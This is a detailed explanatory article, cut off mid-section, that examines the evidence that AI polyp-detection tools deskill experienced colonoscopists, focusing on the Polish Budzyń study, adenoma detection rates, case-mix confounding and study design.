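# How trustworthy is the evidence that AI assistance deskills experts?

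## What deskilling means and how it could be measured

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through using a tool that does all or part of the task. Psychologists studied the problem in airline pilots long before artificial intelligence (AI) reached hospitals. It is being discussed again because AI tools now help with work that used to depend on expert judgement alone, such as reading X-rays or finding growths in the bowel. An expert who relies on such a tool may do worse when it fails. They may also become worse at judging whether its output is right, which is why deskilling appears in forecasts of how well people will oversee AI.

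*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins with an older sense of "deskilling", a reduction in the level of skill that a task requires. A job can become easier in this sense without the person doing it losing any skill. The medical dispute is about the person's unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task with the AI off.

Much of that dispute goes back to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that after four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. Whether the drop is deskilling depends partly on what that percentage measures.

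### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then checks the lining for growths called polyps while drawing the camera back out and watching a screen. Most polyps are harmless, but most bowel cancers start as polyps, and the most common precancerous kind is the adenoma. The endoscopist can usually remove an adenoma during the examination, so colonoscopy prevents cancer as well as finding it.

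Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that analyses the live video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to do about each mark. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with CADe and 36.7% without. At Zhou's own hospital, however, a three-month trial of one CADe device found no significant difference (40.1% with it, 41.8% without), and the unit did not continue with it.

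Each of those percentages is an adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals track the ADR because they cannot directly observe how many adenomas a doctor misses. A study that counted the cancers that grow from missed adenomas would need thousands of patients and more than a decade. The ADR is available as soon as the laboratory has examined the tissue, and a higher ADR is associated with fewer later cancers. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study in which each additional percentage point of ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, a cancer that appears after a clear examination and before the next one is due. The American target for the ADR is now 35%.

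The link between ADR and cancer may not hold at every level of ADR. *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues, 2025) followed the patients of 789 Polish physicians. Among physicians who started below an ADR of 26%, the patients of those who improved went on to develop fewer cancers than the patients of those who did not (31.8 against 40.7 per 100,000 person-years). Above 26%, improvement made no detectable difference. ADR also counts an examination that finds one adenoma the same as one that finds five, so it would not fall if a doctor searched less carefully after finding the first.

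For the question of deskilling, the bigger difficulty is that the ADR depends on the patient as well as the doctor. MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, built a simulation around this fact. They defined a doctor's true ability as the probability of detecting an adenoma that is really there. What the doctor finds then depends on that probability and on how many adenomas the patient has. If patients carry *m* adenomas on average, scattered among them at random (a Poisson distribution), and the doctor finds each with probability *p*, then

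ADR = 1 − e^(−m × p)

which for small values is roughly *m* times *p*: how common adenomas are, times the chance of finding one.

Nobody can tell from a fall in the ADR alone whether doctors have become worse at finding adenomas or patients have fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* cites a pooled estimate that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas, based on studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row. So suppose that *p*, the doctors' chance of finding an adenoma, is 0.74, and that patients have an average of 0.5 adenomas each. The ADR is then about 31%. It drops to about 24% if *p* falls to 0.54, but it drops by the same amount if *p* stays at 0.74 and the average number of adenomas per patient falls to 0.365.

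Real patients vary by more than that. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure is closely related to the ADR, and Norway's national registry prefers it because it needs no laboratory result. With the AI off, their doctors found such a polyp in 55% of patients who came for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, and in 15% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Each additional five years of age raised the odds of finding one by about 17%. Statistical adjustment for these differences helps, but it can only account for differences that were recorded. In the simulation by MacKenzie and colleagues, with 1,000 examinations per doctor, the correlation between ADR and true ability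 rose from 0.89 to 0.95 after they adjusted for the patient's age and sex and the reason for the examination.

### What a lower score can reflect

If unaided detection has fallen and the patients have not changed, the doctor may have lost the skill and no longer recognise a flat, pale lesion even when giving it full attention. Or the doctor could still be able to recognise it but not be looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suppose that people who work with AI tools come to over-rely on them and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when the tools are absent. Whether skill or effort has declined matters in practice, because a reminder or a bit of competition might restore effort within a day, whereas a lost skill needs practice to rebuild.

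Automation bias is different from deskilling, though writers often confuse the two. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, while using the machine, even when it is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter with the same title as the Polish study, calls it an acute failure of judgement at the bedside. With the AI off there is no output to follow, so automation bias cannot explain a fall in unaided performance. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, for instance, confuses them when it describes deskilling as something that over-reliance, "referred to as automation bias", might cause. The distinction affects which studies count as evidence of deskilling. An experiment in which radiologists accept an AI's wrong mark shows that they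 can be misled while using it, but does not show how well they would later read the same image without it.

In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues mainly propose a different reading of the Polish result, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus more on other parts. An endoscopist with CADe might spend less effort scanning every frame for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining, telling dangerous lesions from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

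Reallocation of attention is a reasonable idea, but it has a testable consequence that the letter does not address. If attention moved, some other part of the examination should have improved. The letter treats the Polish study as showing that reallocation is already under way, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data even on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Reallocation can also become deskilling over time. Doctors can shift their attention back at once, but they may have lost skill at a part of the task they have not practised for two years.

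Deskilling differs from never-skilling, in which a learner fails to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the term together with deskilling and mis-skilling (learning something wrong from faulty AI output). It adds that expertise is uneven, so a doctor with decades of practice can still be a beginner with a rare condition. A trainee who never learned to spot flat lesions will score badly with the AI off, just as a deskilled expert would. But the trainee never performed better, so a study that looks for a decline will not find one.

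### Why an unused skill should fade

There is good reason to expect some deskilling even before looking at data from AI users. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. Skilled performance declines after a period of disuse, and it declines more in tasks that demand thought than in mostly physical ones. Skills can fall into disuse even when someone keeps doing the task. A pilot who flies every week on autopilot, for example, stops practising the parts that the autopilot handles. Older automation of this kind follows fixed rules, while AI assistants take over more of the thinking, such as recognising patterns and judging what is likely to happen next. These are the skills that fade fastest, so Macnamara and colleagues expect frequent use of AI to erode skill more than frequent use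 of an autopilot.

They add that the person may not notice the loss of skill. Surgeons who have not operated for a year know they are out of practice, but those who operate every day with an AI assistant see one successful operation after another and never learn how the next would go without help. If that is right, asking experts whether they feel deskilled is a poor way to find out whether they are.

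This argument relied on related research. In July 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no study of how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The related research is extensive and supports the first step of the argument. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimated that people who don't use a skill lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they gained after about thirteen months.

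Those figures do not transfer easily to a senior endoscopist, because they describe people who had stopped using skills with a physical component. A doctor using CADe still looks at the bowel all day, and has usually had decades to overlearn the task. Medicine also has little data of its own. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review, found that most studies measured retention only to see whether a course had worked, and that few covered fully trained physicians. The theory therefore predicts some loss of skill, but gives very little idea of how large or fast the loss would be in someone who still practises part of the skill.

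### The comparison that defines the effect

When an endoscopist has worked with CADe for six months, the AI's effect on their skill is the difference between their current unaided performance and what it would have been if they had spent those months working without AI. Researchers can measure the doctor's current unaided performance, but the alternative never happened, so every study of deskilling has to use a substitute for it.

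A before-and-after study, which compares the same people or sites before and after a change with no group that did not change, uses the past as the stand-in. What it measures is therefore a sum:

observed change = effect of the AI + change that would have happened anyway

If detection would have fallen by two points over those months without AI, then AI accounts for only four points of a six-point fall. Detection could fall without AI because the patients, season or staff changed, or because the first period's results were high by chance. A before-and-after comparison can also hide a loss. A trainee who improves from 25% to 30% while using AI, but would have reached 35% without it, has lost five points, though the comparison would show a five-point gain. For reasons like these, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, grades such comparisons as a "signal",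 enough to suggest a hypothesis, and reserves "demonstrated" for randomised or prospective studies with a suitable comparison.

With a parallel control, researchers compare doctors or examination rooms that got the AI with others that did not over the same months, rather than with an earlier period. They subtract the change in the group without the AI from the change in the group with it, so anything that affects both equally, such as a winter lull or a new referral rule, cancels out. The weakness is that doctors who take up a new tool first may differ from their colleagues in ways that also affect how their detection changes over time.

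In a withdrawal design, researchers measure people before they get a tool, while they use it and after it is taken away. Pedersen and colleagues did this with 13 Norwegian endoscopists, each of whom aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The design compares each doctor with themselves, which removes differences between doctors, and the last phase separates the effect of using CADe from any effect that remains afterward. However, the patients can change from one phase to the next. Among patients of the less experienced doctors, the share who came because of symptoms rose from 52% in the first phase to 63% in the last.

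A study can have the same specialist read the same stored scans before and after a period of working with AI, so differences between cases cannot affect the comparison. This method works well for radiology, where hospitals keep the images, but poorly for live colonoscopy, because the doctor removes the polyps. Specialists may also remember some of the cases, and they know they are being tested.

Only a randomised experiment deals with all the differences between people at once, including those nobody recorded. It assigns people at random to work with or without the AI, then has everyone do the task without it. The group that never had the AI shows how the other group would have done without it, apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. This works only if the experiment randomises the people whose skill is in question. The Polish clinics were taking part in a randomised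 trial, but it randomised whether the AI would be on or off for a given day's examinations. The same doctors worked on both kinds of day, so the trial had no group of doctors who went without AI.

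## The Polish colonoscopy study: what was done and what was found

The Polish clinics had joined a randomised trial called ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), which tests whether CADe helps national screening programmes prevent bowel cancer. The plan is to include about 220,000 people, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, and to follow them long enough to count cancers and deaths. Poland hosted the pilot, which began in December 2021, according to CORDIS's progress report on the EU-funded project, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention*.

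The AI processor came on or stayed off automatically by date, so the trial's random schedule affected everyone who had a colonoscopy on a given day, including patients who had come for a diagnosis and were not in the trial. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic patients. ACCEPT was not designed to answer their question. The trial's entry on the Japanese cancer-information site ganjoho.jp, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* (2021), lists a "learning effect" of AI among the secondary outcomes, but no test of whether unaided detection gets worse.

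### Two three-month windows

The four clinics, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski, introduced CADe between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before with colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it. They also excluded patients with a known lesion, an earlier bowel resection or inflammatory bowel disease, and those who could not safely have tissue removed. They included only doctors who worked in both periods, so a change of staff cannot explain the result.

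Two of the researchers collected the data between April and October 2022 by reading the written reports of the examinations. They could use only what the clinics had recorded at the time, so inspection times are missing. No one calculated beforehand how many examinations the comparison would need.

Zhou, who reviewed the paper for the American College of Gastroenterology, objects that it does not describe in detail how patients came to be in the sample. It is unclear, for instance, whether the random schedule assigned all the AI-off patients in the second period. The four clinics also contributed nearly equal numbers of examinations in the first period (197, 198, 199 and 201). Four independent clinics would rarely match so closely over three months unless someone had aimed for about 200 records from each. In the second period their AI-off examinations ranged from 110 to 192. Budzyń and colleagues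 describe the sample as all eligible diagnostic colonoscopies and mention no target. If there was one, it would also affect the near-doubling of examinations between the two periods, which they attribute mainly to a pause in Poland's screening programme.

The 19 doctors, 16 physicians and three surgeons, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. They had used the AI far less. The second period includes 734 AI-assisted colonoscopies, or about 39 per doctor, and they also used it in some of the discarded first 100 and in any screening examinations. Budzyń and colleagues call this "continuous exposure". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, asks whether someone with 27 years of experience could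 really lose skill in three months. He suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off.

### The fall in detection

| Examinations without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma (ADR) | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
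| Adenomas per patient who had any | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.01 (−0.34 to 0.36) |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Patients with cancer | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (1.2%) | p = 0.35 |

If the doctors had kept up their earlier detection rate, they would have found an adenoma in about 184 of the 648 patients in the second period. They found one in 145, so the finding is based on a difference of 39 patients. The confidence interval is wide. Even if AI was the only difference between the two periods, the true fall in the detection rate could be less than two percentage points or more than ten.

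Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a regression model, which estimates the change as a ratio of odds while holding other recorded factors constant. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of examinations with one divided by the number without, which makes 226 to 569 before and 145 to 503 after. The ratio of the second to the first is about 0.73. Allowing for differences between individual doctors brings it to 0.70, and adjusting for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms (such as bleeding or weight loss) brings it to 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89. Applied to the starting rate of 28.4%, an odds ratio of 0.69 gives an ADR of about 21.5%, close to the observed 22.4%, so it does not mean that detection fell by 31%.

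The adjustment therefore made almost no difference, although the second group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. The researchers kept a factor in the model only if it predicted detection significantly on its own, which excluded bowel preparation, sedation and clinic. Zhou expects that some differences between the two groups of patients still affect the result.

The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). This is consistent with the fall in ADR, since both measures dropped by about a fifth. The count is noisier because a few patients have many adenomas, and the average can shift considerably depending on whether those patients are examined before or after the change.

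The third row of the table is more puzzling, because the average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one stayed at 1.9. If doctors miss a larger share of adenomas, they should also find fewer in patients who have several. But the interval around that comparison extends about a third of an adenoma in each direction, so a modest drop is still possible.

### Advanced adenomas and cancers

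An advanced adenoma is one that is large, usually 10 mm or more, or that looks closer to cancer under the microscope. These are the adenomas doctors most want to remove, and the doctors in the study found them at the same rate in both periods. But there were too few of them, about 49 before and 41 after as calculated from the rates, to show that patients lost nothing important. A fall of a fifth, like the fall in the ADR, would have taken the rate from 0.062 to about 0.049 per colonoscopy. The confidence interval easily includes a fall of that size, and even one of nearly half. By a standard power calculation from the study's figures, the clinics would have needed about 8,000 examinations in each period, roughly ten times what they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a fifth.

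We would also expect detection of advanced adenomas to fall less than detection of other adenomas, even if the doctors really were searching less well, because large growths are hard to overlook. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* cites a pooled analysis of 43 studies in which doctors missed 9% of advanced adenomas, compared with 26% of all adenomas.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals, found that the extra adenomas detected with CADe were mainly diminutive (5 mm or smaller). Doctors found 0.91 of these per colonoscopy with CADe and 0.75 without, while the number of advanced adenomas hardly differed (0.26 and 0.24). Zhou cites a pooled analysis that did detect a gain in advanced growths, from 11.5% to 12.7%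 of patients, but it had a much larger sample of more than 19,000 people across 22 trials. If CADe mainly helps doctors find small adenomas, a doctor who has come to rely on it would be most likely to miss those without it.

We would therefore expect a steady rate of advanced adenomas in a study this small, whether or not the doctors had become worse at finding small ones. Because doctors seldom miss advanced adenomas, the number they find depends mostly on how many the patients have. The steady rate is thus evidence against the second group of patients having been much healthier, but it is weak evidence because there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in all. The six cancers before and eight after are too few to show whether the doctors' skill or the patients' health changed.

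### Days without AI during continuing use

All the clinics kept using AI in the second period. A doctor might work with it one day, without it the next, and with it again the day after. The 22.4% is the ADR on the days without it. Yet in their published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues write that the ADR fell "once AI was withdrawn".

Yuichi Mori, who signed that reply, also co-authored the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues. They point out that they measured doctors after removing CADe, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. They saw no lasting loss and suggest that the Polish effect may fade some time after the AI is removed.

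The distinction matters because a doctor who expects to have the AI back tomorrow may search less hard today, and that lapse of effort could disappear soon after a clinic gave up the AI for good. Researchers who measure performance only between AI days cannot distinguish such a lapse from a loss of skill.

The days in between are the right ones to measure, though, for predicting how doctors would perform if they suddenly lost AI support. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, raises this possibility in the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, for example in a cyberattack. Patients examined that week would depend on doctors who had been using AI until the day before. If those doctors detect less, it matters little to the patients whether the cause is lost skill or lost effort.

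### The limitations the researchers describe

Budzyń and colleagues discuss several weaknesses of their study. They warn that the patients in the two periods may not have been comparable, and that each doctor did too few examinations to be judged individually. They tested only one device, Olympus's ENDO-AID, and only experienced doctors, so the results might differ with other devices or less experienced doctors. Nobody was blinded, since doctors can see whether marks appear on the screen. The first 100 examinations at each clinic, which were discarded, may have given some doctors much more practice with the AI than others. They also say regression to the mean could explain why rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest.

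Another worry is that detection might have drifted over those months for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers respond that the window was short and that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. That is reasonable, but it also makes it harder to believe that the AI destroyed a skill within the same few months. A change in how carefully the doctors searched fits the timescale better. The paper includes both interpretations. Its summary suggests a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", while its discussion suggests a detrimental effect on "endoscopist capability".

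### The letters and the reply

In December 2025, the journal published letters from three groups, along with a reply from Budzyń and colleagues. According to the reply, Kyle Lam's letter was about less experienced endoscopists, whom the study had not included. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the question was important for training and said that the evidence was still scarce.

Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, raised the issue of sessile serrated lesions, flat polyps that are hard to see and can also turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had not counted them, to keep their ADR comparable with the one in older studies that linked ADR to cancer risk. CADe may not help much with these lesions. In the Taiwanese trial, doctors found them in 4.3% of patients when using CADe and 4.8% when not using it. A doctor who waits for CADe to mark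 something could therefore miss them even with it on.

Levartovsky and Kopylov think that doctors do wait in this way. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's gaze travelled less over the bowel lining when CADe was on, and they more often mistook normal lining for polyps. This could explain the Polish result, but the experiment did not show that the habit persists when the AI is off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues accept that deskilling might be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, and call for trials to test this.

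Van de Sande and colleagues, whose letter proposed skill reallocation, treat the fall as real and recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, schedule regular practice with the AI off, and choose systems that show how uncertain their outputs are. Levartovsky and Kopylov also recommend AI-off sessions for trainees. Separate tracking would be useful even to someone who doubts the Polish result, because without it few hospitals could tell whether their own doctors' performance had changed.

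In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues also return to the original paper's larger claim about the randomised trials that support CADe. Those trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it. If the same doctors do both, and using AI makes them worse at unaided examinations, detection in the comparison group will be too low and the AI will look better than it is. They offer their own clinics as an example, since detection was higher on AI days than on AI-off days but no higher than before the AI was introduced. They add that many observational studies have found no benefit from CADe.

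Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. Hsu and colleagues looked for this kind of drift in Taiwan. Enrolment lasted nearly three years, and their unaided ADR was 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second, so it did not decline as the trial went on. But they reported no unaided rate for the same kind of patients from just before the trial, and a drop in the first weeks would have lowered both halves equally.

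The researchers were more cautious about the main finding in their reply than in their earlier statements. They began the paper's discussion by stating that exposure to AI "reduced" unaided detection. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, they said they had expected a small effect at most, and that a six-point drop across several centres indicated "a genuine change in behavior". In the reply, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for high-quality clinical studies to determine "whether this effect is genuine".

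## Checking whether the patients changed

The effect is real only if the patients in the second period had as many adenomas to find as those in the first. Researchers call the make-up of a doctor's patients the case mix. Readers can check much of this with arithmetic alone, because Budzyń and colleagues published the make-up of the two groups and the detection rates for different kinds of patient.

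### Differences the clinics recorded

A change in a group's share of patients should move the ADR by roughly that change multiplied by the gap in detection rate between the group and everyone else. Men, for example, rose from 38.0% of patients to 45.4%. Over the whole study, doctors found an adenoma in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women, a gap of 7.6 points, so the extra men should have raised the ADR by 0.074 × 7.6, or about 0.6 points.

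The median age fell from 62 to 59. This change had the opposite effect and matters more, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues give the number of patients aged 60 or over only for both periods combined (756 of 1,443). Since the median age in the second period was 59, at most half of those patients can have been 60 or over. A reasonable estimate is 55% in the first period and 49% in the second.

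| Patients | Before | After | ADR in this group | ADR in the rest | Expected change in overall ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 22.6% | +0.6 points |
| Aged 60 or over | about 55% | about 49% | 35.6% | 14.8% | about −1.2 points |
| Sedated | 77.1% | 81.9% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 0.0 |
| Adequate bowel preparation | 96.6% | 96.8% | 26.0% | 18.8% | 0.0 |
| Alarm symptoms | 12.5% | 12.0% | 20.3% | 26.5% | 0.0 |

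Each clinic's share of the examinations also changed. The share from the clinic with the lowest starting ADR fell from 25% to 17%, and the share from the clinic with the highest rose from 25% to 30%. By the same method, this should have raised the overall ADR by about half a percentage point. Together, the recorded changes should have left detection almost unchanged, which is why the statistical adjustment made so little difference to the result.

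The two groups of patients differed in characteristics that affect detection, a published objection listed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), but the differences nearly cancel out. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall in the ADR is more striking because more men and more sedation should have raised it. Their argument leaves out the drop in age, which should have lowered the ADR by more than the extra men would have raised it, and sedation made no difference to detection in their own data.

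Comparing patients of the same sex and age group gives a similar result. The ADR fell by 6.7 points among women under 60, by 8.1 among older women and by 8.0 among men under 60, but rose by 1.6 among men of 60 and over. The paper gives a confidence interval of −9.8 to 3.0 for that rise, which must be a misprint, because 1.6 is not at its midpoint. An upper limit of 13.0 would fit. Even with that correction, the interval includes a fall of nearly ten points, so the result for older men does not clearly contradict the results for the other three groups.

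These age bands are broad, so patients could have become younger within them. The youngest quarter of patients were 46 or under before and 44 or under after. If age had the same effect as in the Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues, a shift of one or two years would lower the ADR by about 0.6 to 1.3 points.

### Differences they did not record

Missing reasons for the examination are a bigger gap in the data. The clinics had no reason recorded for 35.1% of patients before and 39.8% after. The reason is one of the best predictors of what a doctor will find. In Norway, doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about 55% of patients who came for surveillance and 29% of those who came because of symptoms.

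Budzyń and colleagues call the reasons for referral "broadly similar" in the two periods, although their own test found a significant difference (p = 0.009). The share of surveillance patients rose from 15.0% to 17.1%, which should have helped detection. The share referred for other reasons, such as diarrhoea or a change in bowel habits, fell from 34.8% to 29.3%. The regression could not correct for these shifts because it divided patients only into those with alarm symptoms and everyone else, so it treated a surveillance patient the same as one with no recorded reason.

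The patients with no recorded reason are unlikely to account for the whole fall. They made up less than two-fifths of the sample, so their own ADR would have had to drop by about 16 points to lower the overall ADR by six. If the Norwegian gap of 26 points is a fair guide, around 60 in every 100 of them would have had to switch from surveillance to symptoms between the autumn and the winter. The ADR also fell in all five referral groups, from 4.2 points among patients with other reasons to 20.8 among the few with a positive stool test, though none of these falls was significant alone.

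Patients within each group still differ. The researchers did not collect data on family history, smoking, body weight or earlier colonoscopy results. Two 58-year-old women with diarrhoea look identical in the data even if one had a colonoscopy three years ago that found nothing and the other has never had one.

Inspection times are also missing. Zhou considers this an important omission because a rushed inspection finds less. But inspection time is part of how the doctor works, so adjusting for it could be a mistake. If working with AI led doctors to search faster when it was off, the shorter search would be part of the effect, and the adjustment would hide it. The times would be most useful for comparing days. Faster inspections on all days after December would suggest work pressure, while faster inspections only on AI-off days would suggest reliance on the AI.

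### The end of the screening programme

Poland's national programme of screening colonoscopies stopped on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics introduced CADe. The ministry's funding for it had ended with 2021, according to the health minister's annual report on cancer policy (Minister Zdrowia, *Narodowa Strategia Onkologiczna*, 2023). The regulation that moved the programme to the national health fund came into force only on 30 June 2022, and the fund issued its contracting rules in September. Most of the second period therefore fell during the suspension. In a before-and-after comparison, any effect of the suspension on the clinics or their patients looks like an effect of AI.

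The most visible change was in the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, which rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Venet Osmani argues that this increase, rather than the AI, could have lowered detection, because doctors with a busier schedule have less time and may be tired. He adds that new technology often brings new workflows, which the researchers did not measure.

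Budzyń and colleagues offer a different explanation for the increase, which is that the clinics had no screening to do and so took more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. In that case the doctors may have been no busier than before. National figures make this plausible. Kancelaria Sejmu's *Pełny zapis przebiegu posiedzenia Komisji Zdrowia* (2022), the transcript of a parliamentary subcommittee meeting, records a health ministry official saying that about 136 centres took part in the programme and performed almost 100,000 colonoscopies in 2021. That is about 735 per centre per year, so four average centres would have lost about 735 screening examinations in three months. The study shows 587 extra diagnostic ones. The four clinics may not have been average, but the lost screening could easily have made room for the extra diagnostic examinations.

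The recorded examinations do not amount to a heavy load either. Spread over 19 doctors, they come to about three a week each before and between five and six after. The doctors must have been doing much else, and the study has no figures for their total work. Evidence on fatigue is also thin. *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday* compared morning, afternoon and evening outpatient sessions at the Norfolk and Norwich University Hospital in 2011 and found no decline in detection. That is some evidence that tiredness over a day does not lower detection, but those patients usually had slots of 30 to 45 minutes, so we can't infer from it what happens when a clinic shortens them.

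The suspension could also have changed who the diagnostic patients were, which seems a more serious objection than workload. Clinics usually see urgent cases first, so patients who came off the waiting list when space opened up may have been at lower risk. Others may have come from the screening programme. It had invited people aged 55 to 64 whether or not they had symptoms, so some people with symptoms could have had their colonoscopy through it. Once it closed, they needed a referral. Świętokrzyskie Centrum Onkologii, a cancer centre in Kielce that was not in the study, told patients this in a notice, *Kolonoskopia tylko ze skierowaniem*.

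If 795 of the patients were the clinics' usual ones, with an ADR of 28.4%, and the other 587 were newcomers, the newcomers' ADR would have to be about 14% for the overall ADR to fall to 22.4%. That is roughly the rate among patients under 60. A difference that large should have shown up in the recorded ages, unless it came from something the clinics did not record. If the newcomers' ADR was 24%, a milder and more believable difference, they would account for about two points of the six-point fall.

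Both the workload objection and this calculation assume that the clinics did only 795 eligible examinations in the first period. The nearly equal counts from the four clinics give reason to doubt that. Even if all four had the same average volume, counts this close would occur by chance only about once in 400 times. Someone may have aimed for about 200 records from each clinic, though this is only an inference. If so, some or all of the increase in examinations may be an artefact of how the records were collected. The workload objection would then lose its main support, and it would matter how the clinics chose which records to include.

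The periods also differed in season, since the first ran from September into December and the second ran until 9 March. With only one autumn and one winter in the data, a seasonal dip would look the same as a loss of skill.

### Detection with the AI on

The second-period examinations done with AI are a partial check on whether the patients changed. The same doctors did them at the same clinics and in the same months as the examinations without AI. If the second-period patients had fewer adenomas, detection should have been low with AI too.

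Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients, an ADR of 25.3%. In the pooled trials that Zhou cites, the ADR with CADe was 1.21 times the ADR without it. The same improvement on the old unaided rate would have produced an ADR of about 34% on AI days. Instead, the ADR was slightly below the rate before anyone had used AI. That difference could be chance (odds ratio 0.80, confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02), but there is no sign of the improvement that CADe was supposed to bring.

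This looks at first like good evidence that the patients had changed. It fits deskilling equally well, though, because a doctor who searches less carefully may find fewer adenomas with the AI on as well, and the AI may make up only part of the loss. We can see why the figures do not settle the matter by writing down three influences on detection. Let *k* be the effect of the period on everyone, through patients, season or workload. Let *d* be the effect of deskilling and *g* the gain from having the AI on. Then

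AI-off rate after = 28.4% × *k* × *d* = 22.4%

AI-on rate after = 28.4% × *k* × *d* × *g* = 25.3%

Dividing the second line by the first gives *g* = 1.13, a gain of 13% from switching the AI on. The first line gives *k* × *d* = 0.79, but *k* and *d* always appear multiplied together, so we can't estimate them separately from these numbers. Both observed rates fit if deskilling cut detection by 21% and the period had no effect, if the period cut it by 21% and there was no deskilling, or if each cut it by about 11%.

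We could separate the period effect from deskilling by assuming that deskilling affects only the days when the AI is off, so that *d* drops out of the second line. The answer then depends on how much CADe helps. If it raises the detection rate by 21%, as in the pooled trials, the period effect alone would have lowered the unaided rate to 20.9%. That is below the observed 22.4%, so there would be no drop left for deskilling to explain. If CADe gives no gain, as in the trial at Zhou's hospital, the period effect would have lowered the rate to 25.3%, and deskilling would account for the remaining drop of about three points. Budzyń and colleagues would have reason to prefer a small gain, since they suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of CADe. But the assumption about AI-off days is unproven, and people's gaze travelled less with CADe on in the gaze experiment, which suggests that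 some of the change in searching happens while the AI is running.

A standard calculation from the published counts gives the three-point advantage of AI days over AI-off days a confidence interval of about −1.5 to 7.5 points. The clinics' data are therefore consistent with both no gain and a gain larger than the one in the pooled trials.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Nobody can now measure what the clinics failed to record, but it is possible to calculate how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to produce the fall. A common way to do this is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2016, according to the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*. It starts from a risk ratio, *RR*, written so that it is greater than 1:

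E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

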